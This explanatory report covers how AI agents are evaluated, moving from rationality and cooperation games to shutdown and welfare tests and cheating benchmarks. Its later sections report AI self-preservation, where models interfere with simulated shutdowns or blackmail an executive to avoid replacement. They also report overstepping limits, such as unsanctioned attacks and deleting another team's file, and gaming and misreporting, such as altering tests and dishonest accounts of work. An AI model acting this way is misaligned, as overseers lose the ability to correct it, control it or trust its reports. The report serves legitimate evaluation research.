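They also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on narrow material. One, trained to write insecure code without mentioning it, averaged about 0.89 and described itself as five different characters when asked who it was. It had also become worse at maths. Another, trained on biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler's, scored 95% on a maths test, against 94% for ordinary GPT-4.1, but still contradicted itself much more often. It sometimes gave Hitler's identity when users asked who *they* were. This is good evidence that a model can become less coherent without becoming less able.

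Models do less well when choosing among options that hardly differ. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models almost never had circular preferences, with scores for avoiding them ranging from 0.957 for a small Qwen 3 model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. But all except one of the models that anyone can download tended to favor the first option listed. Adding an irrelevant option could also change how often a model chose one of the original options over another, and this affected the models with the strongest position bias most. A shopping agent with this bias might buy whatever a seller listed first, even if it could never be led into a circle of losing trades.

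### When is a wrong answer irrational?

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, tried to measure irrationality directly. They argue that a model can have the right values after training and still fail to choose the answers that those values favour. They call the resulting loss "rational value risk":

rational value risk = expected utility of rational answers − expected utility of the model's answers

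On maths and programming tasks, a right answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong answer has a utility of 0. Qian and He assume that a rational model would always be right, so its expected utility is 1. The formula then becomes

rational value risk = 1 − share of right answers = error rate

On two recent maths competitions, GPT-5.5 had a rational value risk of 0.431, which means only that it got about 43% of the answers wrong. The measure doesn't show whether the model was able to solve those problems, so it counts a lack of ability as irrationality.

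The general definition has the same flaw. It compares a model with the best version that any setting of its parameters could produce. But a model with different parameters has had different training, so it may contain information that the original lacks.

Conversational prompts have no single correct answer, so Qian and He used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in for a rational one and had another model judge the answers. On one set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.502 and DeepSeek scored 0.904, a gap of 0.402. Some of that gap must reflect ability rather than rationality. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers on the same prompts, its rational value risk was −0.002, because it rated them slightly above DeepSeek's.

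Some of the experiments come closer to separating ability from performance. When Llama-3.1-8B answered maths problems by majority vote among its own attempts, its error rate fell from 45% with 2 votes to 21% with 32. So the model's most common answer was often right even when a single attempt was wrong. But 32 attempts take 16 times as much computation as 2, so using fewer may be sensible when mistakes do little harm.

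A model's settings can also make it score below its ability. GPT-5.2 got 51% of the competition problems wrong in Qian and He's test. Half of the test was AIME 2025, a contest on which OpenAI had reported a perfect score for GPT-5.2 when it reasoned at length. The low score is therefore poor evidence of the model's limits, and it isn't evidence of irrationality if the model did worse only because the researchers let it reason less.

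### Working out the best choice and making another

Showing that a model is instrumentally irrational requires evidence that it had worked out the better choice. Thomas Schmied and colleagues looked for such evidence in "LLMs are Greedy Agents" (2025). They had Google's Gemma 2 models play a game with several slot machines whose average payouts the models didn't know. A player who always uses the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one.

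A standard rule solves this by giving each machine a score, which is its average payout so far plus a bonus for having had few tries. In one common version, the bonus is

√(2 ln t / n)

where *t* is the total number of plays and *n* is the number of plays on that machine. Suppose that after 20 plays, machine A has paid 0.6 on average over 16 plays and machine B has paid 0.5 over 4.

- Machine A: 0.6 + √(2 ln 20 / 16) ≈ 1.21
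- Machine B: 0.5 + √(2 ln 20 / 4) ≈ 1.72

The player should try machine B, because it has had too few tries to rule out.

Schmied and colleagues told the models to apply a rule of this kind, write out the calculation and then choose. The largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, got the reasoning right 87% of the time. When its reasoning was correct, though, it made the best choice only 21% of the time and chose the machine that had paid best so far 58% of the time. The researchers call this the "knowing-doing gap". Training the models on their reasoning and choices, with rewards for good play, narrowed the gap.

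This is much better evidence of irrationality than a wrong answer, because the model had already worked out the right one. It resembles weakness of will, though it need not involve temptation. The model may have produced the calculation because the prompt asked for it, then chosen by some other process that the calculation barely affected. The experiment also tested models from 2024, before developers commonly trained models to reason at length. Since rewarding good play narrowed the gap between the models' calculations and their choices, the gap may well be smaller in newer models.

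### An AI runs a shop

A slot-machine game lasts only a few minutes, but many agents have to keep to a plan for weeks. In Project Vend, an experiment in spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work.

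The shop lost money, and many of the agent's mistakes didn't involve hard problems. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although nearly all of its customers were Anthropic employees. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

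Holton would call this weakness of will in a person, since the agent dropped a resolution for no good reason. But a language model can use only the text in front of it and any notes it has kept, so it may have lost track of the plan. Anthropic also suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for. If so, the agent may have been giving up profit for something else it had learned to pursue, which isn't the same as failing to act on its goals.

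Later in 2025, in the project's second phase, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London. Anthropic gave the agent better tools, including records of what each item had cost, and added a second agent as chief executive. In most weeks, the shop no longer lost money. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

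Anthropic reported that one of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. The model, tools and procedures all changed, so it's impossible to tell from the project how much of the improvement came from better reasoning. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it lost more than $1,000.

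## Do AI models that reason better act more selfishly?

The agents that ran Anthropic's shop gave too much away, but in 2025 two groups of researchers reported that, in games about sharing and cooperation, models trained to reason often kept more for themselves than models that answered immediately. Newer models don't show this pattern consistently, and keeping imaginary points in a game is weak evidence that a model cares about itself.

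### Six games, with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had eight models play the kinds of games economists use to measure generosity in people. Three games tested whether a model would give something up for others, and three tested whether it would pay to penalise someone who behaved badly. Each model played each game 100 times. The public goods game was the four-player one described earlier, again with 100 points for each player.

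| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Contributed to the pot (of 100) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (of 100) | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41% → 32% |

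Reasoning models cooperated less in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 games with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in only 23. DeepSeek-V3's generosity also depended heavily on the game. It gave away about half its points in the dictator game but cooperated in just 3 prisoner's dilemmas.

The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses a single model with reasoning switched on and off. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the only difference that matters.

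None of the reasoning models was purely selfish. Even DeepSeek-R1 gave away 28% in the dictator game, about the same as the average person. When one player took points from another, o1 gave up points of its own to penalise the taker in 59 games out of 100, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. A player who cared only about points would never do this in a game that ends right after the penalty. The reasoning models from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished more than their non-reasoning counterparts in two of the three punishment games.

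Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before it chose. It contributed 96% of the time with one step and 33% of the time with fifteen, and most of the drop came in the first five or six steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

Finally, they put models in groups of four for ten rounds without telling them that the game would repeat. The GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and the o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to be gains on top of the points members received each round, because a group that contributed everything for ten rounds would gain exactly 4,000. With the received points included, the GPT-4o groups ended with about 7,900 and the o1 groups with about 4,700, so the gap is still large but much less than fivefold.

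In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, the contribution rate started at about 58% and fell below 50%.

### When players can punish free-riders

People often keep cooperation going by punishing those who don't contribute. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each joining one of two groups at the start of every round. Members of only one group could spend tokens to reward or penalise each other after seeing everyone's contributions.

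Each agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied each group's pot by 1.6. If all seven joined the same group, an agent got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, tokens for each one it contributed. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. Both totals include 20 tokens set aside for rewards and penalties. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1, and a token spent on a penalty took 3 from the recipient.

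| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns of play. Llama, GPT-4o and the two other models without special training in reasoning built up cooperation and kept it going. With o1-mini, contributions collapsed towards zero. o3-mini, at its low and medium settings, gave about the same moderate amount every round, whatever the others did. At its high setting, it swung between giving and keeping, as did o1-preview, another reasoning model.

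The reasoning models did worse overall, but o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings. It earned less, partly because its copies penalised each other more. At the high setting, they would have earned more if nobody had contributed or penalised anyone. The researchers ran that setting only once, as they did o1-preview, so the trend could be chance. Still, it doesn't fit a simple rule that more reasoning produces more free-riding.

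In the human experiment that inspired this one, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and used penalties more than rewards. Every model preferred rewards. Llama therefore matched people's contributions by relying more on rewards, which might not work against a determined free-rider.

### Did the pattern hold in 2026?

The models in both studies are now old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer and older models on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. The models include three pairs in which one uses extended reasoning and the other does not.

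| Pair | Cooperation without | Cooperation with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Affonso's games did not show the collapse in cooperation that Li and Shirado saw, even for the DeepSeek pair. One likely reason is that most of the games had ten rounds and the models knew it. A player who thinks ahead can have a selfish reason to cooperate when the game continues, as the human experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma showed.

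Differences between developers were much larger. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Affonso concludes that the developer matters more than reasoning, but the table cited for this gives only averages for each developer. It also lists GPT-5 Nano as a model without thinking, although OpenAI's original GPT-5 models reason by default, so reasoning could have contributed to its low cooperation rate.

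The results also don't show that larger models are more cooperative. Opus cooperated far more than the smaller Haiku, but Opus played only against fixed strategies, once each, while Haiku also played against other language models. Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50%. Both models usually cooperated after a partner cooperated and rarely did after a partner defected, so more cooperative partners would have raised Haiku's cooperation rate too.

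In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all reasoning models, cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. Older models without extended reasoning ranged from 43% to 57%. The newer models cooperated far more with a generous partner (91% of rounds) than with an exploitative one (18%).

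The last round is a better test of motives because the partner can no longer retaliate. Three reasoning models with almost the same overall cooperation rate behaved quite differently in that round. After a game with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 cooperated if its partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's facial expressions. Affonso found that GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, went from 47% cooperation in the ninth round to under 2% in the tenth, so a model doesn't need extended reasoning to defect when its partner can't retaliate.

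The newer models in de Melo and colleagues' study differed from the older ones in much more than reasoning, and they also had to explain every choice, which the older ones did only in a few separate runs. Even so, better reasoning seems to have helped them understand the "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time in this game, often because they were trying to match their partner, while the newer ones always cooperated.

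Results are less reassuring when models make a single decision with no future rounds. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 490 prisoner's dilemmas as realistic crises, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, Gemini 3 Pro 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Two older models without extended reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, chose it 84% and 79% of the time. Some newer models therefore cooperated much less than the older ones, although Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated more than both.

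### What are the models trying to do?

To call a model selfish for keeping points, we have to assume that it wants them. Unlike a person who keeps €10 in an experiment, the model can't spend what it keeps, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it benefits from having the points.

A simpler explanation is that the model follows the role set by the prompt. Li and Shirado's prompt told the model that it was participating in a game and described what it would "earn". In one reasoning chain, GPT-4o itself wrote the last step, "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", but it was breaking down a problem that looked like a textbook exercise with a well-known answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't tell their agents to maximise earnings, but the prompts showed each agent its total so far and its past results with its rank. When choosing a group, the agent also had to "reason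 deeply about the best strategy".

On this reading, reasoning makes a model better at finding the answer the role seems to call for. Someone who buys up every street in Monopoly isn't necessarily greedy. In *GT-HarmBench*, the gains go to someone other than the model. For example, a model that advises a defence minister to press ahead with new weapons may be giving dangerous advice, but the minister's country gets the advantage.

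The cooperative models may not have been generous either. Llama's stated reason for one contribution of 20 tokens was to maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That would be a mistake if it relied on the pot alone for repayment, because a full contribution returned only about 4.6 tokens in a group of seven. A model can contribute because it misunderstands how to make money, as did some of the people who cooperated with computers in public goods games. It can also cooperate out of habit. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners kept changing, but most of the models didn't adjust similarly.

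The way a model understands its partner can change its answer completely. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes prisoner's dilemmas in which the prompt gave a score for how similar the partner was to the model. At least six of nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. This makes sense even for a player who wants only points. Suppose both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If *p* is the chance that the partner makes the same choice as the model, the expected earnings are

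- Cooperate: 3*p*
- Defect: 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating has higher expected earnings when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Some decision theorists would still say the model should defect, because its choice doesn't cause its partner's. But a model that follows the expected-earnings calculation will look selfish with a stranger and generous with a copy of itself, even though its goal is the same in both cases.

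Details that shouldn't matter can also have large effects on cooperation. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout answered without reasoning. It cooperated 100% of the time with no record of earlier rounds, 0.2% with a record of one round, 99.3% with three and never with five. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation often fell faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than in English. A model's degree of self-interest doesn't easily explain either result.

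Models do show at least a consistent way of playing across games, though. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found that a statistical description of a model's play in one of three social dilemmas helped to predict its play in the others. Standard tests of the model's preferences did not reliably predict how it would play.

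### Withholding help for no gain

Models sometimes fail to help even when they would lose nothing by helping, which is another reason not to equate low cooperation with self-interest. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required pieces of information held by other copies. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy of the information. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

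A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted completed about 204 tasks. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, o3-mini 50% and o3 17%. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. When the system answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, which shows that it could do its own part of the work. When the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them and submit their work, o3 reached 15%.

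An o3 agent gained nothing by withholding information, so a desire to maximise its own revenue can't explain this behaviour. It may have treated the task as a competition, or failed to deal with its messages. Trouble with messages is a plausible explanation for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version but did badly when the system sent requests on everyone's behalf.

However, a small bonus for each honest answer improved the performance of the models that had been withholding. The instructions already gave them a sufficient reason to share, so the bonus should have made no difference. The improvement suggests that their own scores influenced these models' behavior, even though their instructions were to care about the group's score.

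Longer reasoning can also make a model kinder if the prompt asks for kindness. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. Some models killed fewer animals when they reasoned more, but only when the prompt included a moral instruction. Across models, the amount of reasoning was a poor predictor of how many animals were killed. DeepSeek V3.1, which reasoned the most, ran down 2.4% of the animals it met, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasoned the second most, ran down 38.7%.

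### Three things called self-interest

People use "self-interest" for at least three things an AI agent might do. It might maximise a payoff because it is playing a role with that aim, as in most of these games. It might try to stay in operation because it can't finish its task otherwise, like the robot that has to fetch the coffee. Or it might care about its own welfare for its own sake. Only the third is self-interest as defined at the start of this report.

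An agent can maximise its own payoff, resist shutdown or care about its own welfare without doing the other two. A trading program can maximise its profits without resisting shutdown. A model might resist shutdown only to finish a calculation. And a model that did care about its own welfare might give all its points away, since the points don't make it any better off.

The distinction also matters for safety because each cause needs a different remedy. An agent that free-rides because its prompt describes a competitive game may stop when someone rewrites the prompt. An agent that resists shutdown to finish its work needs something else, for example a clear rule that allowing shutdown takes priority. If an agent cared about its own welfare, that concern would be harder to remove by changing its task, and it might also give people a moral reason to consider the agent's interests.

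### Simulated shutdowns

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research tested whether models would let someone switch them off. While working on simple problems, each model learned that its computer would shut down before it finished. Several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes interfered with the shutdown and carried on working.

How often models interfered with the shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In an early version of the test, o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Models were also more likely to resist if they were told they would never run again. But in later tests, some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

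Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because the prompt didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. This is good evidence that those models were trying to complete the task and had no strong independent drive to keep running. The result is less reassuring about safety, because real instructions are often unclear, and people need to be able to stop an agent even when they have worded its task badly.

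A team led by Aengus Lynch, working with Anthropic, ran another test the same year. They had 16 models handle email for a fictional company. The models learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace them. Many models threatened to expose the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Models hardly ever did this when there was no plan to replace them and no conflict between their goals and the company's.

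In one variation, the messages said that the replacement would pursue the same goal as the current model. An agent that wanted to stay in operation only as a means to that goal would have had no reason to object, but almost all of the models still resorted to blackmail in some runs. This looks more like self-preservation for its own sake than the behaviour in Palisade's test does.

This still doesn't prove self-interest. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and the messages read like a thriller, so a model may have continued the story in the obvious way. In a related experiment, however, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. We would expect the opposite if it had only been playing along with a fiction. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers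 have since trained newer ones with such tests in mind.

### What do models want for themselves?

To test whether a model is concerned about its own welfare, researchers need to know what would be good or bad for it, if anything is. Asking it is easiest, but models have learned from human writing how people talk about their wishes and fears, and developers train them to talk about themselves in particular ways. Some researchers therefore compare what models say with what they choose.

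Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung studied the preferences of three Claude models in 2025. They asked the models which topics they preferred. Then they let the models move around a virtual environment where each room contained messages on a different subject, and recorded where the models spent their time. In some versions, entering a room cost something or earned a reward.

The models' choices often matched their stated preferences, sometimes even when those choices had a drawback. This is better evidence than survey answers alone, but the match was closer for some models and conditions than for others. Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a questionnaire about well-being, on topics such as purpose and independence. Small changes to the prompt that kept its meaning changed the models' answers. The researchers were unsure whether they had measured welfare at all.

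Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had tried a different method in 2024. They told models to win as many points as possible, but said the highest-scoring option would also cause them pain. Some models switched to a lower-scoring option in most of their answers once the described pain was severe enough. This shows that a model can weigh a description of pain against points. The pain existed only in the prompt, though, so the model may have been working out what a creature in pain would do.

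Developers have begun to run similar tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published an assessment in which the model chose between pairs of tasks or opted out. The model usually opted out rather than do a harmful task, and when allowed to end simulated conversations, it tended to end those with abusive users. Anthropic later let it end such conversations in its chat app, in case the model has welfare that matters.

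The model's choices were consistent with what it said about itself. But Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and that training would produce the same choices in a model with no welfare. And a preference for not helping someone build a weapon concerns the people the weapon might hurt. An agent can hold such a preference strongly without being self-interested, like the soldier who throws himself on a grenade. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed the model, found that the model's statements about its own experience changed considerably depending on how the question was framed.

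Forced choices can make a model look more self-interested. In the *Utility Engineering* experiments, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't reply that it has no well-being to protect. And in Zhou and Ackerman's tests, models did not work harder when offered outcomes they had ranked highly. The evidence for self-interest would be much stronger if a model consistently gave up something it otherwise pursued to improve its own treatment, across many wordings and without having learned to do so in training.

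## What should an evaluation of an AI agent measure, and what may it infer?

When an agent does a job badly, it may have been unable to do better, worked unreliably, pursued something other than the goal it was given, or acted in its own interest. An evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. To find the cause, the evaluator needs both capability evaluations, which test what an agent can do, and propensity evaluations, which test what it tends to do when it could do otherwise.

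### One failure, four explanations

Suppose a theatre manager has an AI agent pay the month's bills from a budget of €10,000. Wages and rent come to €7,000, and a roofer has quoted €2,000 plus 25% tax for an urgent repair. If enough money is left, the agent may spend €800 on renewing the subscription that keeps the agent itself running next month. The bills come to

7,000 + 2,000 × 1.25 = 9,500

Only €500 is left, so the agent shouldn't renew. In ten trial runs it gets this right six times. In the other four it renews anyway and overspends by €300.

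If the agent leaves out the tax, the bills come to €9,000 and the subscription looks affordable. It may leave the tax out because it doesn't know how to handle it, or because it knows how but sometimes forgets. Its training may instead have taught it to grant every request, including optional ones. Or it may have the goal of keeping itself running.

With only ten runs, the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. If the agent failed in 40 of 100 runs, the range would narrow to 31–50%. But repeating the same task won't show why the agent fails. Error-incoherence, which equals the pass rate here, would be 60% under all four explanations. Even an agent that wants to keep running might notice the opportunity only in some runs.

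The evaluator therefore has to change the task. The table gives invented failure rates for four agents, each with a different problem.

| What the evaluator does | Can't handle the tax | Makes careless slips | Tries to grant every request | Tries to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the original task | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Asks only what the bills come to | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Makes the agent check its total before paying | 40% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
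| Offers new costumes for €800 instead of the subscription | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

An evaluator can test capability by asking the agent only for the total. The evaluator should make this as easy as possible by giving the agent a calculator and plenty of time to reason, and should vary the prices and tax rates. Right answers are stronger evidence that the agent can do the sums than wrong answers are that it can't, because an agent can get a sum wrong on purpose but is unlikely to get fifty right by luck.

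The compulsory check tests consistency. It helps an agent that sometimes forgets the tax, but not one that can't calculate it or one that knows the total and overspends anyway. Replacing the subscription with costumes tests the goal, because an agent that overspends just as often on costumes isn't protecting itself.

If the agent overspends only on its own subscription, the evaluator still has to find out why. The agent may want to stay on so that it can do next month's accounts. To test this, the evaluator could tell it that another program will do them equally well. If the agent then stops overspending, it wanted to stay on only as a means to finishing its work. If it keeps overspending under many wordings of the prompt, none of which resembles a story about a machine trying to survive, that is some evidence that it values its own continuation.

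Measuring an agent's regard for a payoff requires a similar comparison. The manager could promise the agent in some runs that any savings will be added to its own score, and in others that they will go to the theatre's funds. If the agent saves more when the savings raise its own score, the score is affecting its choices. This is self-interest only if the score matters to the agent's welfare.

Real agents may have several of these problems at once, so real results would be less clear-cut. The order of the tests also matters, because an evaluator can't call an agent instrumentally irrational without some idea of its goal. Suppose the agent writes that the bills come to €9,500 and that it can't afford the subscription, then renews it. Renewing is irrational if the agent's goal is to follow the manager's instructions, but quite sensible if its goal is to keep running.

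### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to measure how fully a model uses its abilities. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result predicted from abilities − random result)

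A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if they are modest, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

The models worked in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the readings were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging repeated readings reduces this error. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for a single reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 16.

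To estimate a model's ability, the researchers first gave it the measuring job by itself and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the full task. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill predicts towers of 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is

(16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6

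In the other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers while the program sometimes changed their moves or showed them irrelevant Wikipedia passages, or do all of this after measuring the blocks themselves.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring.

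Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. One reading was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements but didn't, and it built poorly matched towers. The researchers found that the longer text in larger tasks did not explain this drop in effort.

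Goal-directedness also differed from success. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were not perfect at the larger task either, but did about as well as their abilities predicted.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Encouragement had a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below the level predicted from its abilities.

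The method assumes that models use their full ability on the short tasks. If a model underperforms there too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also used only block-building tasks and left out reasoning models, which often invented the program's replies, so the results may not hold for today's agents.

The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may have learned in training to keep its answers short, in which case it is pursuing another goal rather than slacking. In the theatre example, a low score would suggest that the agent could have done better, but wouldn't show whether it was careless or wanted to grant requests or keep running.

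A high score can also be a concern. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent will use unethical means to reach a goal only if it is strongly directed towards that goal. An evaluation should therefore also test whether the agent keeps to the rules.

### Capable models that break the rules

Reward hacking means passing the checks on a task without doing the task as intended. An agent told to repair a program might alter the tests that check the repair. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares agents by the share of runs in which they cheated in this way, averaged over 25 scenarios.

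*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. These were the two strongest publicly available models. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

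OpenAI's previous releases don't fit the pattern these figures might suggest, in which more capable models behave better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the exercise more often than the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

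GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI cancelled its release in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

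GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. The three models faced different tests, so the results don't show exactly how conduct changed from one to the next. But they are good evidence that a developer can't assume a more capable model will behave better or worse. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's explanation that training techniques, "and not just raw capability", substantially affect cheating.

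Cheating can also inflate capability scores, so an evaluator who looks only at the pass rate may overestimate what a model can do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes tests of 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. More than a third of the passes therefore involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online.

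### What the cheating rates leave open

The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% is less certain than it looks. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for it. Low rates can also add up. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of tasks, and each task is independent of the others, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

At 4.1%, it is about 98%. Everyday work may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, but a company may give an agent thousands of tasks.

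A low rate of cheating may not carry over to harder work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered a tempting shortcut, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Simple changes to the environment removed about 88% of the cheating without reducing the models' success. Many of the models that cheated could therefore probably have done the work honestly.

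An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may still cheat in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents which rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it, and most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

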